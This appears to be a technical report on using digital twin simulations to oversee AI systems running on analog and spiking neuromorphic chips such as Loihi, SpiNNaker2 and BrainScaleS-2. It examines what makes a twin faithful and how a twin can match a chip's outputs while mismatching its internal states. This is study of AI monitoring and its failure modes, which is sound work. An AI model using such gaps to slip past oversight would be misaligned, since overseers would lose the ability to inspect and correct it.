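# Overseeing analog and spiking AI hardware through a digital twin

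## Analog and spiking chips, and the idea of overseeing them through a simulation

Neuromorphic chips are processors whose design borrows from the brain. A graphics processor (GPU) moves numbers back and forth between memory and its arithmetic units, whereas a neuromorphic chip keeps memory and computation close together. Most neuromorphic chips send information as brief pulses, called spikes, with no signals in between. Some are digital, while others are analog, meaning that they represent numbers as voltages, currents or the resistance of a material and use the physics of the circuit to do the arithmetic.

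Analog and spiking chips are attractive because they could use less energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, chose that figure as the benchmark for a new type of processor, perhaps neuromorphic, that he hopes to develop over 10 to 15 years (Peddie, *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*, 2026). Investors have given the startup Unconventional AI $475 million to build chips from simple elements that interact and evolve until they reach a result, and the company had a first test chip by October 2026 (Nellis, *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*).

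AI systems are harder to inspect on analog and spiking chips than on GPUs. When a model runs on a GPU, an auditor can copy the weights, stop the computation at any step, read every intermediate value and run the same input again. Little of this is possible on an analog chip. One proposed remedy is to run a digital simulation of the chip, called a digital twin, alongside it and inspect the simulation instead.

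### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A spiking network is a neural network whose units communicate by spikes, so that timing can carry information. The simplest model of such a unit in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It has one internal variable, the membrane potential V, which rises as input arrives and otherwise leaks back towards a resting value:

τ · dV/dt = −(V − E) + R · I(t)

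E is the resting value, I(t) is the input current, and R is the resistance that turns current into voltage. The time constant τ sets the speed of the leak. Without input, V moves about 63% of the way back to E in time τ. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and V drops to a reset value. Many versions add a short period after each spike during which the neuron cannot spike again.

Neurons are connected by synapses, each with a weight w. When a neuron spikes, the next neuron receives a pulse of current proportional to w. A positive weight pushes the receiving neuron towards its threshold, and a negative weight pushes it away.

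A simulation with the right equation but a slightly wrong threshold will put its spikes at the wrong times. For example, suppose a neuron rests and resets at −65 millivolts, with a threshold of −50 millivolts and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Given a steady input that would bring V to −45 millivolts if there were no threshold, it spikes every 20 · ln(20/5) ≈ 28 milliseconds, or about 36 times a second. Raising the threshold by one millivolt lengthens the interval to 20 · ln(20/4) ≈ 32 milliseconds and lowers the rate to about 31 spikes a second.

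Networks learn by changing their weights, and some chips do this themselves while they run (on-chip plasticity). The basic rule is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time of the sending neuron's spike. Then the weight changes by

Δw = A₊ · exp(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ · exp(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

where A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible change and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the spikes move apart. A synapse grows stronger if its spike came shortly before the receiving neuron fired, and so may have helped to cause the firing. It grows weaker if its spike came too late to have helped. The rule uses only information available at the synapse, which is why hardware designers like it. It also makes every weight a record of past spike times.

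### Four kinds of hardware

Digital spiking chips carry out these equations with ordinary arithmetic on stored numbers. Intel's Loihi 2 holds up to one million neurons and 120 million synapses, according to *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025). It is the newest chip listed in Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities*. The largest machine built from it, Hala Point, has 1,152 of the chips and up to 1.15 billion neurons in a chassis that Intel compares in size to a microwave oven. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes running a language model across several Loihi 2 chips.

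SpiNNaker2, from Dresden and Manchester, is more general. Its 152 small processor cores compute the neuron equation in software, usually in steps of one millisecond. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) gives its capacity as more than 150,000 neurons. In each step, a core adds up the weights of the spikes that arrived during the previous step, changes V by the slope from the equation times the step length (the Euler method), and sends out a spike for every neuron that crossed its threshold. SpiNNaker2 is the most commercially advanced of the larger systems. The company behind it, formerly SpiNNcloud and now Sparxity, has installed a machine with 656,640 cores, or 4,320 chips, at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany (Peddie, *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*, 2026). Sparxity (2026) plans to aim its next generation at running AI models.

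Mixed-signal chips use analog circuits for neurons and synapses, and digital circuits to carry spikes and settings. On BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, a capacitor holds each neuron's membrane potential as a voltage, and charge leaks away through a resistance. The designers chose these components so that the circuit's physical behavior approximately follows the neuron equation, instead of computing it numerically. The neurons can also follow a richer model that adds an exponential rise near threshold and a slow adaptation. The circuits run about a thousand times faster than biological neurons (Müller, Arnold and colleagues, 2022, *A scalable approach to modeling on accelerated neuromorphic hardware*), so a time constant of 20 milliseconds in the brain becomes 20 microseconds on the chip.

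The same circuits can do the multiplications of an ordinary neural network, as *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes. The input sets the length of a current pulse and the weight sets its strength, so the pulse's charge, which is current multiplied by time, represents the product of the two. The charges from all synapses in a column collect on one capacitor, which adds them, and a converter turns the resulting voltage into an 8-bit number.

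These systems are small. One BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neuron circuits and 131,072 synapse circuits. In *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025) describe a rack-mounted case that holds 24 chips, or about 12,000 neurons. The first systems are in place at Heidelberg, though the prototype they measured linked only four chips. They see a way to reach at least 120 chips, and *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) proposes scaling further by joining the analog chips to a mesh of small digital routing chips. Unlike BrainScaleS-2, DYNAP-SE, a mixed-signal research family from Zurich whose second generation appeared in 2024, runs its analog neurons at roughly the speed of biological ones, which suits signals from sensors.

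Analog memory arrays store each weight as the conductance of a device. A voltage applied to a row drives a current through every device in that row, equal to the voltage times the device's conductance, and the currents in each column add up where the wires meet. The array therefore performs a whole matrix multiplication in one step, where the weights are stored. In July 2026, a group at Peking University published such a chip in *Science*. It uses phase-change memristors, devices whose conductance depends on how ordered their material is, and it reconstructs the folded surface of the brain 50 to 478 times faster than advanced GPUs, as Kira reported in *Chinese researchers develops world's first neural dynamical system chip* (2026). The conductance of phase-change material drifts after programming. Engineers normally try to suppress this drift, but the Peking chip uses it as part of the computation,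 according to Newsbeast's *Κινεζικό έξυπνο τσιπ χαρτογραφεί τον εγκέφαλο 478 φορές ταχύτερα*. This makes the chip harder to simulate, because the simulation must model the drift correctly to get the right answer.

Self-assembled nanowire networks are the least developed of the four. Researchers make one by putting a drop of liquid with suspended nanowires on an insulating surface. The wires settle where they fall, so nobody chooses the layout and no two networks are the same. Signals cross between wires at junctions, whose conductance changes as metal filaments form and break under an electric field. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum whose latest references are from December 2022, Rager and Webster describe networks that can classify images when researchers train only a simple readout on the network's signals. They knew of no training algorithm that works purely by changing the network's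 own connections.

### Why the state is hard to read

On a digital chip, the weights are numbers in memory that someone with the right access can copy. The other types differ from this to varying degrees. BrainScaleS-2 stores a digital setting for every synapse, so in one sense it has a file of weights. However, two synapses with the same setting deliver somewhat different currents, because manufacturing leaves fixed differences between circuits of identical design (device mismatch). In a memory array, each weight is a conductance, which can only be learned by measuring it, with some error. A nanowire network has no list of weights in any useful sense, only interconnected junctions that its electrodes probe from outside.

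Measuring points are also scarce. Each column of BrainScaleS-2 has an 8-bit converter, which gives a coarse reading of many neurons in parallel. One additional converter records finer traces of single neurons. Spikes are much easier to record because they travel through digital circuits and are sent off the chip. An observer can therefore have a good record of the spikes but a poor one of the voltages that led to them.

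An overseer also cannot stop the chip to inspect it. Müller and colleagues write that the analog circuits of BrainScaleS-2 "can neither be interrupted nor exactly repeated", and they liken work on the chip to a physical experiment in a laboratory. A debugger on a digital machine freezes the program between two instructions, but the voltage on a capacitor keeps leaking while it is being read.

The hardware can also change during use. The synapses of BrainScaleS-2 contain sensors that measure how closely the sending and receiving spikes follow each other, which timing-based plasticity depends on, and two processors on the chip can read these sensors and rewrite the weights during a run. Digital chips can change too. In the learning system of *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2*, a misclassified input causes the chip to store a new reference pattern. An older copy may therefore lack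 something the chip has since learned, though making a new copy would fix this. Getting an up-to-date copy of a nanowire network would be harder, because electric fields change its junctions, so a strong enough test signal would alter the network being tested.

### What makes a simulation a digital twin

A digital twin is a simulation of a particular physical device, updated with data from that device. The name originated at NASA in 2010, and most of the practice comes from manufacturing and maintenance. The twin of a gearbox, for example, uses vibration measurements from that gearbox to predict when a tooth will break.

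Engineers often sort such simulations by how data move between the device and its copy. In a digital model, people transfer data by hand in both directions. A circuit simulation that uses values from the design documents is one example, and it does not update itself when the chip changes. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically only from the device to the copy. For a chip, recorded spikes, temperatures and calibration measurements would continually adjust the simulation. A digital twin in the strict sense also sends data back automatically, so simulation results can, for example, trigger a recalibration or halt the chip.

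Writers on neural hardware use "digital twin" more loosely than writers on manufacturing do. *Beyond Silicon* (Fischer, Ay and colleagues, 2026), a survey of neural networks built from physical materials, calls a simulation a digital twin when researchers train it with standard software and then transfer the finished parameters to the device in one step. Under the manufacturing definition, that simulation is only a model. For oversight, the flow of data from chip to simulation matters most, because without it the simulation becomes out of date. The automatic return path from simulation to chip can be left out unless someone wants a shutdown that doesn't wait for a human.

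The distinction between a chip-specific twin and a population model probably matters more. A chip-specific twin uses parameters measured on the chip it represents. A population model draws its parameters from the spread typical of that type of chip, so it matches no individual chip. It can show that chips of some design tend to behave well, but not that the chip in a particular product does.

A good chip-specific twin restores the visibility and control that are lost with analog hardware. An overseer can pause the simulation, read any membrane potential, change one weight and rerun the same input to see the effect. The results apply to the chip only as far as the twin and the chip agree, and agreement can mean anything from giving the same final answers to firing the same spikes at the same times.

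Fischer and colleagues name the "reality gap" as the main limit of training in simulation. A network that works on the computer can fail on the device because the simulation leaves out noise, manufacturing tolerances and nonlinear effects. Accurate results typically require calibrating the simulation to the specific device. An overseer who relies on a simulation faces the same gap, and errors may be harder to notice. Engineers can tell that training has gone wrong because the chip does its task badly, but a faulty inspection may still produce a reassuring report.

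### Where the oversight proposal comes from

The idea of using the simulation for oversight rather than training goes back at least to Rager and Webster's post. They argued that AI safety research should pay attention to neuromorphic hardware because cheap and efficient hardware of this kind could spread, and they knew of no active research on interpreting AI at the hardware level or on interpreting spike-based computing. They noted that a 97-page review of the field from 2022 had only one paragraph on misaligned AI. They were measured about the present danger, since the nanowire networks of the time had mostly short-term memory, which they thought made long-term self-improvement less likely.

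The suggestion takes up one sentence and rests on a method called physics-aware training. Each round of training starts by feeding an input and a set of adjustable parameters into the physical device and measuring the output. A digital model of the device then estimates how slightly different parameters would have changed the output, and an external computer uses that estimate to improve the parameters. Rager and Webster expected nanowire devices to be trained this way, and wrote that the external device "may serve as a useful reference to further understand nanowire dynamics".

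This is a more modest claim than the one later sections examine. The post does not use the term "digital twin", and it discusses understanding the dynamics of nanowires in general, not overseeing a device in service. In the scheme it describes, the external computer is no longer needed once training ends, which is when oversight would begin. In physics-aware training, the real device produces every output, so the digital model only has to give roughly the right direction for the updates. A model accurate enough for that can still be far too rough to inspect in place of the device.

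The suggestion does suit nanowire networks well. Every network comes out different, so a model based on the design would be of little use, but a model that engineers fitted during training at least describes that particular network. To use it for oversight, someone would have to keep the model after training, continue to feed it measurements from the device, and regularly test whether the two still match.

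Nobody appears to have published a case of overseeing a neuromorphic AI system in use through a digital twin. Among the most closely related work, *Neuromorphic Parameter Estimation for Power Converter Health Monitoring Using Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) reverses the roles: a spiking network, intended for low-power neuromorphic hardware, helps to form the digital twin of a power converter and estimates the condition of its components. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) comes closer. It proposes continuously updated twins that would support simulation and diagnosis, but of living neural cultures rather than chips.

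One reason for the absence may be that little is at stake so far. The chip company Innatera sells a spiking microcontroller called Pulsar, and *Innatera’s Pulsar Delivers Brain-Inspired Computing to Power-Constrained Edge AI Devices* (Cox, 2026) describes its use in doorbells that use radar to tell people from pets and moving bushes. Hardly anyone would pay for a digital twin to oversee a doorbell. Oversight through a twin therefore has no track record, though it can draw on simulations that engineers built to train and calibrate chips. Engineers mostly judged those simulations by whether the chip then did its task well, which is an easier test than an overseer would need to set.

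## What counts as a faithful twin

A digital twin can match every answer its chip gives and still have the wrong weights and voltages, which are what an overseer wants to inspect.

### Levels of agreement

| Level | The twin and the chip agree if | They can still differ in |
|---|---|---|
| Identical state | every stored value is the same at every step | their response to a change that nobody has tried |
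| Internal variables | membrane potentials and similar variables stay within a stated tolerance | spikes, when a potential only just reaches threshold |
| Spike times | each neuron spikes at nearly the same moments | membrane potentials and weights |
| Statistics | firing rates, correlations and the like are similar | which neuron fires when |
| Task output | both give the same answer | everything inside |
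| Response to interventions | the same change, such as silencing a neuron, has the same effect on both | anything that the change does not affect |

A twin whose state is identical to the hardware's also meets the next four levels, because spikes, statistics and answers all follow from the state. Only digital hardware allows an identical state, since analog voltages vary continuously and a digital twin can't reproduce them exactly.

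A twin whose membrane potential stays close to the chip's at every moment must also match its spikes, but one that is close only on average can miss some. Take the neuron from the previous section, with a threshold of −50 millivolts and a reset value of −65. If the chip's potential peaks at −49.9 and the twin's at −50.1, the chip spikes and the twin doesn't, and a moment later the two are 15 millivolts apart. A twin that always stays within one millivolt must therefore have the same spikes as the chip. But with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, the gap fades so quickly that one missed spike adds only about 0.3 millivolts to the mean error over a second.

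Comparing spikes requires a distance between two lists of times. The van Rossum distance replaces every spike with a pulse that jumps to 1 and then decays with a time constant τ_R. Adding up the pulses turns each list of spike times tᵢ into a curve, and the distance measures the gap between the curves:

f(t) = Σ exp(−(t − tᵢ)/τ_R), summed over all spikes up to time t

D² = (1/τ_R) · ∫ (f_twin(t) − f_chip(t))² dt

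A single missing spike gives D² = 1/2, and a single spike that arrives δ late gives D² = 1 − exp(−δ/τ_R). With τ_R at 20 milliseconds, a delay of about 14 milliseconds therefore counts as much as a missing spike. The Victor–Purpura distance adds up the edits that turn one list into the other. Inserting or deleting a spike adds 1, and moving a spike adds q for each second of movement. The user must choose a timescale for either distance, and a long one makes almost any twin look good.

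In *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi (2026) ran a model of a worm's 302-neuron nervous system on Loihi 2 and on the standard simulator NEURON, and compared the results using both distances. Only two neurons, which sense touch, spiked. The two platforms differed by one spike per neuron, and the van Rossum distance between them was 73% of the distance between Loihi's spikes and a random spike train with a matched average rate. The membrane potentials agreed much less. Their correlation was 0.43 in the full network and −0.14 in a model of the two touch neurons alone, where the peaks came at slightly different times. Rosen and colleagues attributed this to differences between the neuron and synapse models on the two platforms, not to the hardware.

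Their voltage errors also show how much better a simulation can look when inactive neurons are included in the average. The error was 3.9 millivolts over the 18 active neurons but only 0.24 millivolts over all 302, because the other 284 stayed near rest, where any simulation would have been right.

Some comparisons cover only statistics. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) checks a new simulator against an established one by comparing the spread of firing rates, the irregularity of the spikes and the correlations between neurons over 15 minutes of simulated time. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) compares neurons one by one, but only by their average firing rates, and finds that some groups fire noticeably more or less than in the reference simulation. If the spike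 times match, the statistics match too, but the reverse isn't true. If two neurons swapped their activity throughout a run, the overall spread of firing rates would stay the same, but if one signals "stop" and the other "go", the machine would do the wrong thing.

Matching the chip under interventions doesn't fit neatly into this order. A recording of one run matches the chip perfectly at all the other levels for that run, but it cannot show what would have happened if someone had silenced a neuron. To predict that correctly, the twin needs to follow the same rules as the chip, and comparing the two on ordinary runs tests those rules only indirectly.

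### A definition in four parts

Calling a twin "faithful" means little without four further pieces of information: the quantity compared, the tolerance, the range of inputs and the length of time. A twin is faithful in the quantity q, to within a tolerance ε, over a set of inputs U and a time H, if

d(q_twin(u, t), q_chip(u, t)) ≤ ε for every input u in U and every time t up to H

Here d is whatever distance suits the quantity, such as a difference in millivolts or the van Rossum distance between the spikes up to time t. A smaller ε, a wider U or a longer H makes the claim stronger. Rosen and colleagues' comparison, for instance, covers one constant stimulus and 300 milliseconds of biological time. Treating agreement as a matter of degree is common in control-system testing. *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) defines it as a measurable closeness between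 the outputs of a model and its implementation.

The definition needs an extension for noisy hardware, which can give a different result on every run. In formal verification, where engineers try to prove that a machine will stay within safe limits, a common solution is to let the model produce a set of possible behaviors and to require that everything the device does falls within the set. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, compare three versions of this requirement:

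- **Reachset conformance:** at each moment, the device's output lies in the range that the model allows for that moment.
- **Trace conformance:** the model can reproduce each whole sequence of outputs in a single run.
- **Simulation conformance:** the model can reproduce the whole sequence of outputs together with the internal states.

Their example of the difference between the first two is a pendulum at rest, which a random nudge moves to a or −a. In their model, the pendulum is still at that position one step later. The allowed positions are a and −a at both steps, so reachset conformance would also accept a pendulum that jumped from a to −a, although no run of the model contains that jump.

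Each stronger version of conformance lets an engineer apply more conclusions about the model to the device. Reachset conformance is enough for claims such as "this output never occurs". Trace conformance also covers claims about the order of events, such as "output B never follows output A". Claims about internal states require simulation conformance, and establishing it requires measuring those states in the device. This is a problem for an overseer, who wanted a twin because those states are hard to measure.

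These relations are also one-sided. If nothing in the model's set of behaviors is dangerous, nothing the device does is dangerous. But the set may include behaviors that the device can never produce, so a danger found in the model may be a false alarm. An engineer can make almost any model conform by widening the set, but this causes more false alarms, so Lützow and colleagues look for the smallest set that still contains the measurements. They also note that minimizing a model's average error puts no limit on its worst error. They tested the method on two simulated systems and an industrial robot, so it is still unclear how well it would work for a chip with hundreds of neurons.

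### The repeat baseline

An analog chip doesn't repeat itself exactly, so its twin shouldn't have to match every run exactly. A better standard is the repeat baseline, which is how closely the chip's own runs agree when the settings and inputs are the same. For example, Huhle, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Reproduction of AdEx dynamics on neuromorphic hardware*, repeatedly switched on a steady current into one neuron of BrainScaleS-2, with identical settings, and recorded its membrane potential. The recordings began to diverge after the second spike. A twin of that neuron that diverged from a recording at the same rate would match it as well as the chip's own repeat runs do.

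A twin that only just meets the repeat baseline may still have a constant error as large as the chip's noise. Suppose that at some moment the chip's potential varies from run to run around an average value, with standard deviation σ. The root-mean-square difference between two runs of the chip is then √2 · σ. For a run of the chip and a noise-free twin with a constant error b, it is √(σ² + b²). The two figures are equal when b = σ. Averaging many runs of the chip would expose the error, because the average of n runs has noise of σ/√n while b stays the same.

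The baseline has to measure the same quantity as the comparison with the twin, using the same inputs and length of time. A chip may repeat its firing rates well but its spike times badly, in which case a twin that matches the firing rates well has achieved little. For a deterministic digital system, the baseline is exact agreement. Rosen and colleagues got the same spike and voltage comparison results for every random seed, so noise can't explain any of their mismatch. Their reference was a random spike train, which is a much easier standard than a repeat baseline because beating it shows only that the simulation is better than chance.

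### The oversight argument

Suppose an overseer inspects a twin, finds nothing wrong and concludes that the chip is safe to use. The conclusion rests on four premises:

1. The twin matches the chip on everything that engineers measured.
2. Therefore the twin's internal states match the chip's, including those that nobody measured.
3. Therefore what the overseer finds in the twin also holds in the chip.
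4. All of this remains true for new inputs and at later times.

The evidence on these premises comes from circuit design, calibration and neuroscience. None of the studies below was designed to test oversight, and several involve no hardware.

### Agreement with a chip, or with another simulation

The first premise requires measurements from a chip. Papers on new hardware often compare one simulation with another instead, and readers can mistake the results for evidence about a device.

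Ranjan, Thakral and Sehgal (2026), in *Photonic convolutional neural network with pre-trained in situ training*, describe an analog chip that would recognize handwritten digits by computing with light. They trained the network in a digital twin that matches what they call the hardware simulator to within 10⁻¹⁵, roughly the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. Nobody has made the chip yet, so the match is between two programs. But the trained network got 97.45% of digits right in the twin and only 84.96% after they transferred it to simulated hardware with no imperfections. If the twin matched the whole network this closely, accuracy should not have dropped, so perhaps the match applies only to the parts. Adding losses of light, manufacturing errors and stray heat lowered accuracy to 83.54%, and further training on the simulated hardware raised it to 94.49%.

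*Memristor-Based Spiking Neural Network Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Task* (Qu, Utailawon and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that steers a predator towards its prey. It has four inputs, 30 hidden neurons and one output, the steering angle. The angles for the analog design came from HSPICE, a program that simulates electronic circuits in detail. Over 1,300 steps, they had a correlation of 0.98 with the angles from ordinary software, and a mean squared error of 0.004. This is useful evidence that the circuit design computes roughly the right function. It can't show how any particular chip would differ from the design, since a simulated circuit has only the imperfections that somebody put into it. The correlation also measures agreement only in the task output.

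Both papers state that their results come from simulation. A reader who sees only the 10⁻¹⁵ or the 0.98 may mistake it for a measurement of how well a twin matches a device.

### Equal outputs with different internals

The second premise can fail even when the twin reproduces every spike of a real chip. Consider a single leaky integrate-and-fire neuron and write x for the height of its membrane potential above rest:

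τ · dx/dt = −x + R · I(t)

If all of the neuron's input weights double, the input current I doubles, and 2x solves the new equation. If the threshold is also twice as far above rest, the neuron reaches it at exactly the same moments as before. (In this example the neuron resets to its resting value. Otherwise the height of the reset value has to double as well.)

The neuron from the previous section has its threshold 15 millivolts above rest and a steady input that would bring it to 20, so it spikes about every 28 milliseconds. The doubled neuron has its threshold at 30 millivolts and an input that would bring it to 40, so it also spikes every 20 · ln(40/10) ≈ 28 milliseconds. You can't tell them apart from a spike recording of any length. But when the first neuron's potential is 10 millivolts above rest, the doubled neuron's is 20, and all of its weights are twice as large.

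This failure is fairly harmless. The two neurons are always the same fraction of the way to their thresholds, so an overseer can use either to tell correctly how close the neuron was to firing. One good voltage recording from the chip would also reveal the scale. But the difference matters when something acts on the voltage directly. A 6-millivolt disturbance takes the first neuron 40% of the way from rest to threshold, but the second only 20%.

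A more serious internal difference can mislead an overseer about what a neuron does. Suppose neurons A and B receive the same input and always fire together, and both connect to an output neuron that fires when it receives a total weight of 2. In the chip, A's connection has weight 2 and B's has weight 0. In the twin, A's has weight 0 and B's has weight 2. Every neuron in the twin still fires at exactly the same times as its counterpart in the chip. If an overseer silences A in the twin, the output neuron keeps firing, and the overseer concludes that A doesn't affect the output. But silencing A in the chip would stop the output neuron from firing. Recording more spikes wouldn't reveal the difference unless some input made A and B fire separately.

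Neuroscientists have long studied this problem because real nervous systems have it too. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes model circuits that all produce the pyloric rhythm, which drives part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. The circuits fire in the same order with similar timing, but seven of their 15 parameters vary across more than 94% of the range the modelers allowed. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has many more parameters than its activity has independent features, so many parameter combinations must produce similar activity. Disturbing the circuits can reveal differences in their parameters. For example, injecting current into a network of oscillating neurons shifts their timing by amounts that depend on the connections between them.

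The same thing happens when engineers fit parameters on analog hardware. Huhle and colleagues tried to recover four settings of their BrainScaleS-2 neuron from its voltage trace. Three of the settings control adaptation, a slow current that builds up with each spike and holds the neuron back. A lower value of the setting for how fast this current fades could offset a higher value of the setting for how much each spike adds to it, so different combinations gave similar traces. In *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware*, Kaiser, Müller and Schemmel (2026) estimated seven parameters at once. Their estimates showed signs of bias, but neurons with the estimated settings still behaved much like the target. That was good enough for their purpose, which was to get a neuron with a certain behavior, but someone who infers a chip's parameters from its behavior could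 get them wrong.

If two sets of parameters produce the same behavior under the conditions that engineers tested, an overseer who only has questions about behavior under those conditions has no reason to care which set the chip has. The difference matters for questions about which part of a network does what, and for questions about behavior once conditions change. If A's connection weakens with age, for example, the chip's output will suffer, but the same change in the twin will have no effect.

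### Matching states, wrong rules

The third premise can fail even if the twin's internal states match, because a model can have the right state at each moment and still be wrong about how that state will change. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, demonstrated this on a simulated neuron that follows the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, whose three hidden variables, n, m and h, describe how channels in the cell membrane open and close. They trained models on the neuron's current and voltage alone, then tried to read the hidden variables off the models' internal states.

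In experiments where the voltage followed a set program, the fastest variable, m, could be read off with an R² above 0.99 (where 1 is a perfect match). But for a model with three internal dimensions, the rate of change of m implied by the model's own rules had an R² of only 0.27. The checking method probably didn't cause this low score, since models built from the true equations in disguised form scored at least 0.97 on the same check. The score above 0.99 is also less impressive than it looks, because voltage alone predicts m with an R² of 0.976.

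An overseer with such a model could read roughly the right value of m at a given moment, but the model could be wrong about what would happen if m were changed. Many of the most useful things to do with a twin, such as silencing a neuron or changing a weight, depend on predictions of this kind. Response to interventions therefore needs its own tests, and some of those tests have to involve the chip.

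Zang and colleagues also found that a model scores better when it receives measurements from the real system as it runs. In experiments where the voltage could vary freely, they recovered m with an R² of 0.89 using the measured voltage, but only 0.41 using the model's predicted voltage. Engineers can test a twin of a spiking chip in two similar ways. In a replay, they feed the spikes recorded from the chip into the twin, so that each simulated neuron gets its true inputs. In a free run, the twin gets only the external inputs and its own errors affect what follows, so a twin that scores well in replay may still score poorly.

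### New inputs

The fourth premise is that the twin stays accurate on new inputs and at later times. Accuracy at later times depends mostly on how the chip drifts and learns, but new inputs are a problem even for a system that never changes. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) studied the problem of new inputs in a simulated zebrafish whose true circuit they knew. They used a language model to guide a search for programs that could predict the activity of 36 neural units while the fish watched moving patterns. The best program was nearly perfect on new recordings of the three patterns used in the search, but its errors rose sharply on a fourth. It had mostly missed the connections that carry signals from one group of neurons to a later group, and relied instead on connections within the later group that do not exist in the true circuit.

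Lueckmann and colleagues then repeated the search with a description of the circuit's layout, including which connections exist but not how strong they are. The best program from this search handled the fourth pattern much better, with an error in the connections more than 30 times smaller and an error in the response to a sudden disturbance more than five times smaller. This is encouraging for twins of designed chips such as BrainScaleS-2, whose wiring is known. A twin built from the circuit's equations starts with much of the information the second search had, which a twin of a nanowire network would lack. However, the fitted neurons above show that parameters can remain uncertain even when the equations are known.

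In the zebrafish study, the true equations of the circuit, when run without the visual input, predicted activity less accurately than a forecast that it would not change. A chip's twin could fail in the same way if it lacked one of the inputs that drive the chip, and an engineer who judged the twin by its score alone might replace the right equations with wrong ones.

Testing can't cover every input. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) acknowledges that engineers can check conformance on the samples they have but can't prove it in general. Lützow and colleagues bound the probability that a new run will fall outside the model's set of behaviors. The bound assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which is reasonable for a robot that repeats similar movements all day but much less so for an AI system that meets unusual situations or receives inputs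 from someone trying to make it misbehave.

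## Digital spiking chips that software can reproduce exactly

Digital spiking chips are the best case for oversight through a twin, because a program can have exactly the same state as the chip. That state is a finite list of integers, and at every time step the chip computes the next list from the current one:

next state = F(current state, inputs, random numbers)

If the twin and the chip have the same state at some step, and both apply the same F to the same inputs and random numbers from then on, their states match at every later step. Anything an overseer finds in the twin, including the effect of silencing a neuron, therefore holds exactly for the chip. All working chips of the same design follow the same F, so nobody has to measure each chip's quirks.

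F includes the neuron equation, the number of bits in each integer, the rounding rule and the order in which the chip updates its synapses and neurons. The twin also needs the chip's starting state, including any spikes still travelling between neurons, and a log of every input and the step at which it arrived. If the chip uses random numbers, the twin needs the same ones. Digital chips usually generate them with a fixed formula, so the formula and its starting value (the seed) are enough to reproduce the sequence.

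### One update by hand

On Intel's first Loihi chip, the predecessor of Loihi 2, each neuron has a synaptic current I, which jumps when a spike arrives and then fades, and a membrane potential v. Michaelis, Lehr and colleagues (2021), in *Brian2Loihi*, built an emulator of this chip on top of Brian, a standard simulator of spiking networks. Leaving out an optional constant input, their update for a neuron with one synapse is:

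I_new = I − round(I · δ_I / 4096) + J · s

v_new = v − round(v · δ_v / 4096) + I_new

Here s is 1 if a spike arrives and 0 otherwise, J is the synapse's weight, and δ_I and δ_v are decay settings between 0 and 4096. Rounding is always away from zero. If the new v exceeds the threshold, the neuron spikes and v returns to zero.

With a decay setting of 410 and no incoming spike, a current of 1000 should lose 1000 · 410/4096 ≈ 100.1 in one step. The chip rounds this up to 101, which leaves 899, whereas floating-point arithmetic (the usual way for computers to handle fractions) leaves 899.9. One step later the figures are 809 and 809.8. After 49 steps the chip's current is exactly zero, but the floating-point current is still 5.7.

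These gaps are small next to Loihi's thresholds, which can be as high as 8.4 million, so they rarely decide whether a neuron spikes. But a network of 500 neurons that runs for 100,000 steps compares a potential with a threshold 50 million times, and some of those comparisons will be close. Rounding can also affect the final answer. *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2025) describes spiking networks that solve equations from engineering and reports larger errors on Loihi 2 than in floating-point simulations, probably because of the conversion to integers.

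The order of updates matters as well. Michaelis and colleagues observed that Loihi updates its synapses before its neurons. Brian does the reverse by default, so the emulator did not match the chip until they changed the order.

### A chaotic network without a single wrong spike

To test the emulator, Michaelis and colleagues ran the same network on it and on a Loihi chip. The network had 400 excitatory neurons, which push other neurons towards their thresholds, and 100 inhibitory neurons, which push them away. Forty sources of random spikes supplied background input, and the weights stayed fixed. The activity was highly chaotic, yet the emulator and the chip produced identical spikes over 100,000 steps.

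Chaos only amplifies existing differences, so it can't make identical runs of the chip and the emulator diverge. It also makes the test more demanding. The effect of a slightly wrong rounding rule might fade in a stable network before it changed any spikes, but in a chaotic network a single wrong spike would probably have disturbed much of the later activity. The perfect match is therefore strong evidence that the emulator has the right rules, at least for the features this network used.

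The membrane potentials matched too, except during the short time after a spike when a Loihi neuron can't spike again. The chip counts this time in the memory that normally holds the potential, while the emulator keeps the potential at zero. This difference doesn't affect the spikes, but an overseer who compared raw memory would have to know about it.

Intel's *Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Network with Lava*, a tutorial for the company's Loihi software, shows the effect of a nonzero starting error. It runs a chaotic network of 400 neurons in software, once in floating-point arithmetic and once in Loihi's integer arithmetic. The spike times diverge after the first few steps, although the overall activity stays similar. The causes include rounding during the run and slight changes to the weights during conversion. A floating-point twin of such a network might still predict how active the chip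 will be, but it would soon be useless for explaining why a particular neuron fired at a particular moment.

### TrueNorth and its simulator

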